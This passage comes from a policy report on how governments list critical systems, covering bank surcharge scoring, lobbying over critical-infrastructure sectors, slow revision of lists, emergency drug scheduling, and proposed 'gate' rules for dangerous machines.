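For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. They express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2% of the total gets 200 points. The bank's score is the weighted average of these results, with a cap on the category for lack of substitutes. A bank with 130 points or more goes on the list. Supervisors may add a bank below that line if they judge it important enough, but the list depends mainly on the score.

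The list has five levels, called buckets, and banks in higher buckets face a larger capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
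| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Suppose a bank has 1.8% of the sample's total for size, 2.0% for links to other firms, 1.5% for lack of substitutes, 3.5% for complexity and 3.0% for activity across borders. The average is 2.36%, or 236 points, which puts the bank in bucket 2, with a capital surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. If those assets are $600 billion, the bank has to hold an extra $9 billion of capital.

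The FSB released the latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4. Bucket 3 holds Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas went up from bucket 2, and the Japanese bank MUFG went down to bucket 1. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) gives their new surcharges as 2% and 1%, respectively.

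Complexity had the largest effect on the changes in scores. It was also the main reason for the moves a year earlier, when, according to the FSB (2025), two banks went up and Deutsche Bank went down.

Moving to a higher bucket does not always increase the surcharge a bank must meet. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its move to bucket 3 would bring a 2% surcharge from 1 January 2028. A separate surcharge for banks important within Europe will also reach 2% that day, and the bank has to meet only the higher of the two, so the move adds nothing to its surcharge requirement. It would, however, raise the bank's minimum ratio of capital to total exposures, measured without risk weights, from 3.85% to 4.10%.

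The formula leaves much less to argue about than FSOC's method does. The Basel Committee publishes the thirteen indicators for every bank in the sample, so a bank can check its own score and its rivals'. Regulators do not have to predict which bank will fail or vote on each one. Choosing equal weights still took judgement, but regulators made that choice once for all banks.

Averaging scores would be dangerous in a gate list because an average can hide one extreme value. A firm that handled 10% of the sample's payments and did nothing else would get 1,000 points for that indicator, which has a weight of 6.67%, so its total would be about 67 points, far below the cut-off. A small DNA synthesiser would also score low if its score averaged its price, its owner's size and its ability to make part of a virus. A gate list should include a machine based on its most dangerous ability, whatever its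 other scores.

Second, the score measures a bank's share of the total, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, all the scores would stay the same. A gate list needs a fixed threshold, because if every laboratory doubled its number of synthesisers, an attacker would have twice as many to choose from but a score based on shares would not change.

### Shrinking for the year-end

Most of the indicators measure a bank on one day, usually 31 December. The invented bank with 236 points is only a few points above bucket 1. Suppose it holds 4.5% of the sample's off-exchange derivatives. If it cuts that share to 3.3% by the end of December, its score falls by 8 points (120 points times a weight of 6.67%) to 228. Its surcharge then drops from 1.5% to 1%, which lowers its required capital by $3 billion, and it can start to rebuild its holdings in January.

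Economists have found banks doing something very like this. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their surcharges. Banks have other reasons to look smaller on 31 December, such as taxes based on that day's balance sheet. But the reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score, and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, so the formula probably explains much of the drop. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) found that American banks lowered their surcharges mainly by cutting derivatives in the last quarter.

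Behn and colleagues warn that this behaviour can make banks look less important than they are and distort their ranking. It may also leave customers short of some financial services at the end of the year.

The obvious remedy is to measure more often. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed averaging most indicators over the year, so that a bank would have to stay small for months to benefit. BNP Paribas's 2026 classification was still based on data from 31 December 2025.

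Owners of machines could do the same if a gate list relied on counts that are easy to change for a short time. If a law applied to laboratories with ten or more synthesisers on 31 December, a laboratory with eleven could lend two to a neighbour until January. If it set a threshold for remotely controlled generating capacity, owners could disconnect the remote control on the day of the count. It is much harder to hide what a machine can do. A synthesiser that can make long strands of DNA can do so all year, and an inspector can test it on any day.

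### Clearing houses and payment systems

FSOC can also designate financial market utilities, the organisations that move money and securities between financial firms, under Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act. This power has caused far less trouble. One example of a utility is a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of a security and completes the trade if either fails. Designation takes the same two-thirds vote, including the chair's, and brings stricter rules for managing risk.

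In July 2012 FSOC designated eight utilities, including the clearing house for most American share trades and a private system for large payments between banks. FSOC chose them for the services they provide. If the clearing house stopped working, the stock market would be in serious difficulty the same day, even if it had a small staff and a modest balance sheet.

Clearing American share trades is also a narrow enough function to identify the organisation, unlike CISA's "supply water", because very few organisations do it. This is the closest financial regulation comes to listing devices by what they can do. It works partly because there are few utilities, whereas a rule for circuit breakers or synthesisers would have to cover many more owners.

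FSOC's 2023 document on analysing risk also covers how it designates financial market utilities. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the 2026 proposal would remove specific mention of these utilities from the methods, though FSOC would keep the power to designate them.

A utility is designated mostly because losing it would cause harm, but a payment network can also cause harm while working perfectly. In February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials to send payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York carried out some of them, and the thieves got away with $81 million. No list of vital institutions would have stopped those payments, but a check on the orders themselves might have, such as a rule requiring a second approval from a separate system before a large sum could go to a new recipient.

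## Lobbying to get on a list or stay off it

A bank that shrinks its balance sheet for the year-end is adjusting to regulators' existing list. Owners can also lobby officials or lawmakers to add an entry, delete one or rewrite a definition. A simple prediction is that they will seek listings that carry benefits and fight those that carry duties.

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because a trade group may ask for a change that officials already planned to make. The most convincing evidence is a draft that officials copied, a text that changed after an objection, or a recorded vote. Often the only evidence is the order of events.

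### Staying open in the pandemic

CISA's March 2020 guidelines on essential workers gave companies an unusually strong reason to call themselves critical. California's stay-at-home order exempted people needed to keep the federal critical infrastructure sectors running, so a company in one of those sectors could argue that it had a right to stay open.

On 9 May 2020, Tesla sued Alameda County for keeping its Fremont car factory closed, claiming that the county could not override the state's exemption for critical infrastructure. Tesla dropped the suit eleven days later, after the county had accepted a reopening plan, so no judge decided whether that label gave the company a right to operate.

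The first version of CISA's guidelines, on 19 March, did not mention gun shops. The second, on 28 March, included them, along with gun makers and shooting ranges. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, had lobbied for this, and its request may well have contributed. But gun owners were also suing states over closed shops, which gave officials a separate reason to act.

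The evidence is much stronger for meatpacking. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained emails in which the industry's main trade group sent the Department of Agriculture a draft executive order on keeping plants open. About a week later, on 28 April 2020, President Trump signed an order that resembled it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act rather than on CISA's guidelines, but it made the same claim, that closures would undermine critical infrastructure.

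None of these companies took on a security duty in exchange for staying open. An owner who insisted in 2020 that its plant was critical might therefore argue the opposite if critical systems had to be proof-gated.

### The campaign for a space sector

Space companies and their allies have spent years asking for space to be made a sector. In 2022 CISA recommended that the White House consider adding space and the bioeconomy to the sixteen sectors. The space news site Payload reported that in 2023 a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill to designate space as a sector, while the National Security Council was reviewing the question. Ted Lieu, a Democrat behind the bill, said the label would help the industry get attention.

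The case for listing space systems is that much else depends on them. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of a group that space companies use to share threat warnings, told a House subcommittee that power grids and financial markets take precise timing from satellites, and that ships and aircraft navigate by them. More than 14,500 satellites are active. Visner said the group's members regard space systems as critical and asked for a national research effort on protecting them, but declined to recommend how the government should organise their security.

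The campaign to make space its own sector has not succeeded so far. When the Biden administration rewrote the policy in 2024, it kept the same sixteen sectors. A senior official explained that space was already part of many of them, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo on key sectors* (2024). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official who worked on the question, blames the difficulty of getting every agency to agree on which one would lead the sector.

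So the prediction is right about who asks for this kind of listing, but asking was not enough. Disagreement inside the government can keep an industry off a list it wants to be on.

### The push for an AI sector

The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector followed a narrower proposal to do the same for data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. On 29 April, a House subcommittee asked four witnesses whether data centres should have their own sector. The United Kingdom has already decided that they should. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the market.

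Three witnesses were in favour, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*: Visner, Robert Mayer of the telecoms trade group USTelecom, and Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reports that Montgomery pressed the idea for space systems as well as data centres. The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's information-sharing body, took no position on a new sector but said that data centres were already part of the discussions on critical infrastructure.

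In June the American Security Project, a think tank, also complained in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) that data centres had no designation and that no agency was responsible for analysing new risks to them. It wanted a streamlined federal framework, partly to reduce barriers to building more data centres.

The broadest proposal came in August, when the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published *The Invisible Backbone* (2026). The group wants the President to designate a sector covering AI models and their software, the data centres that run them, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. It argues that so many services depend on a few models that one attack could spread across several sectors.

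#### What designation would unlock

An AI sector would get a lead agency, a place in the government's regular plan for national risks, and intelligence reports on the threats it faces. Americans for Responsible Innovation also suggests that the lead agency could help arrange financing and faster permits for construction. CISA gives existing sectors free help responding to attacks, as well as security software and threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

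The main duty would be to report cyberattacks once CISA's reporting rule is final. The nonprofit separately asks for enforceable security standards, starting with a congressionally mandated audit of data centres. AI companies would therefore get most of the benefits first, and the most expensive duties would depend on later decisions.

CISA's own test for a new sector also treats designation as a benefit. The agency proposed four conditions in 2021:

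1. The sector's assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting them would do debilitating damage to security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage the sector's risks well enough.
4. The sector would gain from the coordination that a designation offers.

The fourth condition suits a voluntary partnership but would not suit a gate law, because a gate mostly protects people near the machine, and the machine's owner may gain nothing.

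#### Who objected

Some objections concern the label's value. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks data centres are already critical in practice, but warns that a label without capable agencies behind it would "trade substance for ceremony". His warning has some merit, since Montgomery, in written testimony published with Visner's, put CISA's vacancy rate at 40% in key areas and said the President's budget would cut its funding by another $707 million.

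Others doubt that the sector system can handle AI. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, expects the government to designate AI companies eventually, but told CyberScoop that the existing sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they work. Hayden predicts a dispute over which agency should lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more say than CISA in the Trump administration's AI policy. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued in March 2024 that critical-infrastructure policy is unfit for regulating AI because its boundaries are so unclear that it could cover almost anything.

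#### What the administration has said

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had been unenthusiastic about the idea before the August proposal. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he described AI as something derived from critical infrastructure, but said "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", such as data centres and communications. He also said CISA was moving away from labelling whole industries and towards identifying the systems that adversaries would target.

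The White House has since set up an AI task force without CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts warn the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The nonprofit's plan for CISA to lead an AI sector therefore looks unlikely for now. A formal sector may also matter less now because, according to Hayden, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors under the new ANCHOR-CI councils.

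The AI case fits the prediction only loosely. The named proposers are think tanks, a nonprofit and a telecoms lobbyist, and none builds leading AI models or runs one of the three big cloud services. They may want the listing because it could bring duties later. Those who campaign to list another organisation have different reasons from a firm that wants to be listed itself, and a gate list will attract both.

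### The technology exemption of 2013

Business groups were resisting security requirements for critical systems well before the AI debate. In 2012 the US Chamber of Commerce and others objected to a Senate bill that would have let the government set such requirements for the most critical private systems. The sponsors rewrote the bill in July to make the standards voluntary and to protect companies that met them from some lawsuits. The Chamber still opposed it, partly because it expected voluntary standards to become compulsory. On 2 August the bill got 52 votes, with 46 against, but it needed 60 to advance. A second attempt failed in November.

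The changed text and the votes are good evidence that opposition mattered, though many senators also had their own objections to regulation.

President Obama then acted alone in February 2013, setting up the Section 9 list through Executive Order 13636. The order barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from listing "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". The list could therefore include a power company, but not the operating system on its computers or a popular email service.

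The 2012 bill had contained a similar exclusion for commercial hardware and software. Presumably, technology companies wanted the exclusion and officials kept it to avoid another fight. But the order gives no reason for the clause, so the text alone cannot show who obtained it.

The exemption is defensible because the same software may run a hospital, a school and a games console, and only the hospital needs special protection. A rule for the software would burden every buyer, whereas a rule for the hospital can cover how it uses the software. But the exemption removes the products most likely to carry one flaw into thousands of sites. A gate list with the same clause might exclude a mass-produced motor controller because anyone can buy it, even if the controller runs dosing pumps in half the country's waterworks.

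### The bills on systemically important infrastructure

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers, officials and outside experts that Congress had created, proposed that the government identify systemically important critical infrastructure. Its owners would accept stronger security requirements in exchange for more federal help. According to PubKGroup, a legal news service, owners who met the requirements might get protection against lawsuits and priority for federal aid after an attack.

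Lawmakers tried two versions:

- In October 2021 John Katko, a Republican, and Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have let CISA designate such infrastructure and give its owners priority for help. It never became law.
- In July 2022 the House added an amendment by James Langevin, a Democrat, to its annual defence bill. It combined support for listed companies with duties to give the government information. Banking trade groups asked Congress to drop it, and the final act in December left it out.

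The outcome fits the prediction, since the version with duties drew organised opposition, but this does not prove the banks caused the proposal to fail. Negotiators on a defence bill drop many provisions from the House text, and the proposal's backers Katko and Langevin both left Congress in January 2023.

Owners avoided duties set by Congress, but the executive branch still listed them. PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It* reports that CISA had begun mapping "primary systemically important entities" while lawmakers were still debating. The 2024 memorandum then ordered a list even though Congress had not passed a statute. By then, the 2013 list had around 500 entries, according to Nextgov.

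#### The industry's best arguments

Duplicate regulation is the strongest argument for staying off a list, at least for banks. A bank already answers to several regulators, and another agency could ask for the same facts in a different format, taking staff time away from fixing weaknesses. The argument is much weaker for water utilities, since GAO found no federal cybersecurity regulation specific to water.

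Owners also object to paying for measures of unproven value. MetLife won in court partly because its regulators had refused to weigh the cost of designation. The Congressional Research Service accepts that owners may have to pay significant up-front costs to increase security, although the public shares the risk. A waterworks that pays for a gate, for example, shares the benefit with the people who drink its water.

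A third objection is that a list of a company's most important systems would be useful to an attacker who stole it. That is a good reason to collect little information and guard it well, but not to leave the systems unprotected, because Chinese hackers have already broken into American power grids and water utilities without such a list.

### Why states fought a label with few duties

The dispute over election systems does not fit the simple prediction. On 6 January 2017, after Russian interference in the presidential election, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election infrastructure part of the government facilities sector. The designation covered voting machines, voter registration databases and polling places. It gave states priority for federal cybersecurity help, which they could decline, and Johnson promised it did not mean "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion".

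Many state officials opposed designating election systems as critical infrastructure. They objected to federal involvement in a job that the Constitution leaves largely to the states, and they doubted that the limits on that involvement would last. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, passed a resolution against the designation in February 2017. The Trump administration kept the designation, and by the 2018 elections all fifty states had joined a new centre for sharing information about threats to election systems.

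The states were probably too pessimistic about this label, but their worry was reasonable. CISA's pandemic guidelines were also advisory until some states gave them legal force. Owners respond to a listing's current terms, but also to the duties they expect it to bring later and to who would gain power over them. A government that introduces a "voluntary" gate list should expect owners to act as if it will become compulsory.

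### Who would organise around a gate list

A compulsory gate list would impose immediate costs and delays on owners, so they are the side most likely to organise. Suppose a power company has 400 breakers that need gates, and each gate costs $25,000 to buy and $5,000 in lost work during installation. The company faces a bill of $12 million, so it could rationally spend up to $2.4 million on lobbying that has a one-in-five chance of winning an exemption. If the gates would prevent $30 million of expected damage a year, spread over 60 million people, each person would gain 50 cents a year, so hardly anyone would write to a legislator in support of the list.

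Owners can get what they want without defeating a law, by asking for a narrower definition, a higher threshold or a longer deadline. The European Commission, for example, now proposes to relax supervision for many mid-sized companies. Owners can also wait for a law to expire, as the American rules on chemical security did in 2023.

Some companies would lobby for a longer list. Makers of secure hardware and sellers of verification services would gain from every new entry, whether or not the machine was dangerous. In the data-centre debate, Matt Wyckhouse, founder of the security company Finite State, told ClearanceJobs that a new sector should require continuous, evidence-based checks across the whole supply chain. The advice may be sound, but security companies would sell the checks. Owners who had already fitted gates might also want the law to cover their competitors.

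#### Choices that change the incentives

Published criteria would make special treatment easier to see. If the law covers any controller that can close a generator's breaker on a remote command, an official cannot quietly leave out one company's controllers. Companies would then lobby for exemptions covering a whole class of device, like the one for commercial technology in 2013. The law could require the regulator to publish the reason for each exemption and an estimate of how many machines it leaves without gates. It could also make every exemption expire after three years unless the regulator renews it.

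Paying for the hardware would remove most of the owners' reason to resist. If the government bought the power company's gates, the company would pay only for installation, at $5,000 per breaker or $2 million in all, and the same one-in-five chance of exemption would be worth $400,000. But a grant of $35,000 per breaker would leave the company $5,000 better off on each one, giving it a reason to seek gates for machines that didn't need them. The government should therefore pay no more than the actual cost, and only after an inspector has confirmed that the machine belongs on the list and that the gate works. Owners would still have some reason to object, because they would bear the risk of a gate blocking a legitimate command.

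The law could address the complaint about duplication by making one inspection count for every regulator. A waterworks that had proved its lye limit to the gate inspector would not have to prove it again to the drinking-water regulator.

A right of appeal would give an owner with a good case an alternative to fighting the whole law. Under the 2013 order, the Secretary had to tell owners confidentially that they were on the list and why, and let them submit information and ask for reconsideration. An appeal against a gate should depend on a fact that an inspector can test, such as whether a remote command can close the breaker. An owner who merely can't afford the gate should get a grant instead. Anyone who appeals should have to keep the remote connection switched off until the appeal is over.

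## How often the lists are revised

Even a list that withstands lobbying can go out of date as new machines come on sale and attackers learn new methods. Most designation regimes therefore set an interval for review, but few have kept to it.

| List | Interval in the rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US sectors | "Periodically" since 2013, and at least every five years since 2021 | Sixteen sectors since 2013 |
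| US asset list | Every year | No approved list for fiscal 2010; the latest public count dates from May 2021 |
| NIS2 registers | First register by April 2025, then a review at least every two years | Four states still had no complete national law in July 2026 |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | First list by July 2026, then a review at least every four years | Seven states faced court action in April 2026 for not passing the law |
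| SIFIs outside banking | Every designated firm at least once a year | No firms left to review since October 2018 |
| Global banks | Every year | A new list every November since 2011 |

The global bank list has the best record of revision, probably because revising it takes little judgement. The asset list depends on nominations that many states have stopped sending, and FSOC's designations committee went more than four years without a meeting.

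Even a list that is revised on time can be slow to take effect. BNP Paribas's new surcharge, for example, starts two years after the date of the figures it is based on.

### The US sector list since 1998

Presidents have made most of the changes to the American sectors, usually when they rewrote the whole policy.

| Year | Sectors | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8 | First list: information and communications, banking, water, transport, energy, emergency law enforcement, fire services, emergency medicine | The economy and government need these systems for their minimum operations |
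| 2003 | 17 | Added food and agriculture, chemicals, dams, nuclear, defence industry, commercial facilities, government facilities, post and shipping, national monuments; split information technology from communications; merged police and fire services; widened emergency medicine to all healthcare | A terrorist attack on them could have national impact |
| 2008 | 18 | Added critical manufacturing | Failures can spread through supply chains |
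| 2013 | 16 | Merged post and shipping into transport, and monuments into government facilities | A general effort to clarify federal roles |
| 2024 | 16 | Nothing | Space was already part of many sectors |

The 1998 directive also named four functions that the federal government controls, such as intelligence and national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* (2015). The directive set a goal of protecting everything on the list by 2003. But in December 2000, a commission set up by Congress found that the new centres for sharing threat information were "still embryonic", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 review.

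The 1998 list of sectors left out chemical plants, dams and nuclear reactors, though they had been dangerous for decades. The government added them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed its view of what terrorists might do. The 2003 directive included damage to public morale among the reasons for protection, which helps to explain the sector for national monuments. It also directed agencies to guard against efforts to "exploit" infrastructure as well as destroy it, which brought it a little closer to covering harm from misuse.

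Critical manufacturing was the only sector that the Secretary of Homeland Security added without a new presidential directive. The Department of Homeland Security's *Designation of the National Infrastructure Protection Plan Critical Manufacturing Sector* (2008) explains that manufacturers had made their supply chains more efficient but left them with less spare capacity, so one failure could spread widely. The department looked for four kinds of harm similar to those used for the asset list, but it published minimums for two of them. Mass evacuations had to last at least six months, and disruptions of government or essential services had to last more than a week. The department also counted industries whose disruption would cause major interruptions in another critical sector and affect the whole country.

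The department chose four industries for the new sector: primary metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment. The designation took effect on 3 March 2008. The department published its reasons on 30 April and gave the public until 10 May to comment on how to fit the sector into its plans. An official could therefore add a sector quickly, though this was easier because the label imposed almost no duties on manufacturers.

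The White House directive of February 2013 kept this power and required the Secretary to evaluate the sectors "periodically". It cited federal priorities that had "shifted and expanded" over the previous decade as the reason for the wider reorganisation. No Secretary has used the power to add a seventeenth sector, although Jeh Johnson added election systems to an existing one in 2017.

In 2024 the Biden administration left space and the bioeconomy off the list of critical-infrastructure sectors, although CISA had recommended both two years earlier. Nextgov reports that officials planned to reconsider space later, perhaps as part of another sector, but it gives no reason for omitting the bioeconomy. The bioeconomy's omission matters more for proof-gating, because laboratories with DNA synthesisers would probably have fit best in that sector.

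### Waiting for national laws in the EU

A listing rule can be years old before any company has to obey it. The EU adopted its first cybersecurity directive in 2016, and Pinsent Masons' *NIS2*, a law firm's briefing, dates its effect to 2018. NIS2 replaced it in December 2022, with a deadline of 17 October 2024 for national laws. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline. The European Commission then pursued the others:

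- **November 2024:** It sent formal letters to 23 states, including Germany, France and Poland. The European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024) names them all.
- **May 2025:** It sent 19 states a final warning before court action.
- **August 2025:** Eight states still had no law, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025).
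- **July 2026:** It took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump-sum fine and daily penalties.

Governments taken to court can usually avoid fines. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* explains that they usually pass the missing law while the case is under way, and the Commission then withdraws the case before the court rules. Ireland expected to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission had already proposed amending NIS2, partly to clear up uncertainties that officials blamed for some of the delay.

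Some states have also been late to implement the companion directive on physical resilience. On 29 April 2026, less than three months before states had to identify their critical entities, the Commission took seven states to court for not having passed the necessary law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*. Spain, France and the Netherlands were in both groups.

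The EU could shorten the wait by putting a gate list in a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. But national governments may still have to set the penalties. The EU's regulation on the digital security of financial firms, for example, gave them until January 2025 to do so. Spain, France and Latvia had not reported all their measures 18 months later, according to the European Commission (2026).

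### The American rule on reporting cyberattacks

The United States has spent even longer on a much lighter duty, that of reporting cyberattacks. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which required CISA to write the reporting rule. Covered companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

CISA published a draft in April 2024. It would cover any company in a critical sector that exceeds the government's size limits for a small business or meets a test specific to its sector. CISA argued that attackers are more likely to target large organisations and that the consequences of such attacks are likely to be worse.

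Many companies had expected CISA's cybersecurity reporting rule to cover only operators of especially critical systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA estimated that size alone would bring in more than 30,000 organisations, about a tenth of the total. The draft had no sector-specific test for dams, commercial facilities, food and agriculture, or oil and gas, so the owner of a small dam could be left out regardless of how many people lived below it.

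CISA received hundreds of comments on the rule, many asking for a narrower scope, and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. In February 2026 it announced meetings to ask, among other things, whether to drop the size test, but postponed them when its parent department ran out of funding. In July officials expected to finish the rule by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

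More than four and a half years after Congress acted, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The delay may produce a better rule, since the objections to the size test were reasonable. But this rule only requires companies to fill in a form, and owners would probably fight much harder over one that made them buy hardware.

### How fast AI changed in the meantime

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. On 9 June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That month the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear how much the model improved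 flaw-finding in practice.

The whole episode, from restricted preview to general release, took about two months. None of the lists above could have responded in that time.

Reviewing a gate list more often would shorten delays only modestly. If a regulator reviews the list every two years, a danger that appears at a random time waits an average of one year for the next review. Suppose a new entry then takes 18 months to become binding and owners need another year to install the gates. The average total delay is three and a half years, and annual reviews would reduce it only to three. Most of the delay comes after the review, so a faster procedure would help most there.

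However, a gate list would not have to change every time a model improved. If the list describes devices by the harm they can do, its entries for dosing pumps and circuit breakers might last for decades, because that harm does not depend on the attacker's skill. The assumptions about attackers would go out of date much sooner. For example, a regulator might exempt a controller because only an expert team could break into it, and an AI system might later do it in an afternoon. The list would also omit any dangerous machine invented after it was written. A fast revision procedure is most useful for these two cases.

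### Emergency scheduling of drugs

American drug law has had a fast procedure since 1984. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. To add a drug in the ordinary way, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department. It also has to weigh eight factors and offer a hearing, which can take years. Emergency scheduling is much shorter:

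1. The DEA identifies a drug that is not in any schedule and is not an approved medicine.
2. It considers three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, the scale of abuse and the risk to public health.
3. If it concludes that listing is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, it publishes a notice and informs the health department.
4. After at least 30 days, it can place the drug in Schedule I.
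5. The listing expires after two years. The DEA can extend it by one year if the ordinary procedure has begun.

The DEA has told Congress that it used this power 13 times from 1985 to 2010, for 25 substances. It has used it far more often since 2011, because chemists were slightly altering banned drugs to make new ones that were not on any schedule. In 2018, instead of listing fentanyl variants one by one, the DEA temporarily listed a whole class of them by their chemical structure. A gate list that described devices by what they can do, rather than by model number, would likewise cover new models without having to be revised for each one.

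Congress can extend the time limit. It did so repeatedly for the fentanyl order, then made the order permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the DEA issued it as a temporary measure.

Haste has also caused legal trouble. The DEA used the emergency power to list MDMA (ecstasy) in 1985 before the Attorney General had formally delegated it to the agency, and federal appeals courts later rejected prosecutions that relied on the listing. The Supreme Court upheld the power itself in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The statute bars direct court review of an emergency order, but the Court accepted that a defendant could challenge the order at a criminal trial.

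The 30-day notice has given the DEA time to reconsider at least one decision. In August 2016 the agency announced that it would list the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. Users and members of Congress protested, and the DEA withdrew the notice in October.

### An emergency procedure for gates

Unlike a drug dealer, who can obey a ban by stopping sales, a waterworks has to keep treating water while it waits for a gate. An emergency order for machines should therefore require something owners can do within days, such as disconnecting a pump from the internet or having a second person approve each change of dose. Regulators could then use the ordinary procedure to decide whether the machine needs a gate.

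This would also make mistakes cheaper. Suppose an emergency order tells 3,000 waterworks to disconnect their dosing pumps, and each spends $400 a week on staff to adjust them by hand. If the alarm proves false after ten weeks, the order has wasted $12 million. An order to fit gates at $30,000 each would have wasted $90 million, and the waterworks probably couldn't return them all. Manual control is also risky, since a tired operator can get the dose wrong, so the regulator should not leave such an order in force longer than necessary.

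Copying the ban on direct court review would be a mistake, because an owner would have to break the order and face a penalty before a judge could hear the case. A gate law could let owners sue at once but keep the order in force until the court decides. MetLife's case took about 15 months from the lawsuit to the judgment, so a court working at that speed could rule before a two-year order expired.

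### Automatic triggers and expiry dates

Lawmakers could save more time by setting the criteria for listing machines in advance, as the global bank formula does for banks. A gate law might cover any synthesiser that can make DNA strands above a set length, including future models. Manufacturers would have a reason to design machines that stop just short of the limit, much as banks shrink for the year-end. The regulator would still need the emergency power for dangerous machines below the limit.

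Basing a trigger on what AI systems can do would be harder. A law might tighten the rules once a model reached a certain level of hacking ability, but Epoch AI's mixed findings on Mythos show how much the result would depend on the test. Owners could argue in court for years about whether a model had reached that level. An attack on one machine of a listed type would be easier to prove, but someone might already have been hurt by then.

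There should also be a consequence when a regulator misses a deadline. When CISA missed the deadline for its reporting rule, companies still had no duty to report. In 1984, by contrast, Congress banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. This gave industry a strong interest in seeing the standards finished, and the agency issued the last major batch in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. A gate law could likewise put a proposed entry into force automatically if the regulator had not accepted or rejected it within a year. A careless draft could then become law because an agency was short of staff, so the automatic version should probably require only the temporary safeguards.

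Expiry dates force someone to review old decisions, but they favour whoever gains when nobody acts. If every entry expired after five years, owners could wait for a busy legislature to forget the renewal. It would be safer to let exemptions and emergency orders expire, but keep permanent entries on the list until the regulator publishes its reasons for removing them.

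## Lists that start from the hazard: grid controls, chemicals and pathogens

Hazard-based lists start from something that can do harm, whereas most of the regimes covered so far start from an organisation or a service and measure how much people would lose without it. Regulators choose a physical quantity or a capability, such as pounds of chlorine or megawatts under a computer's control, and set a threshold. They then list everything that meets the threshold, regardless of who owns it.

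US regulators have used this method for the computers that run the power grid, for dangerous chemicals and for pathogens. In each case they named specific systems, sites or organisms and imposed binding rules in tiers, with the strictest rules for the worst hazards.

| | Grid computers | Chemicals | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | How much power a system can disrupt within 15 minutes | How many pounds of a listed chemical a site holds | Whether a laboratory holds a listed organism or toxin |
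| Tiers | Three | Four | Two |
| Scale | About 1,673 US organisations under the grid's reliability standards | More than 40,000 sites screened, about 3,200 kept | About 230 registered organisations |
| Status | In force | Lapsed in July 2023 | In force |

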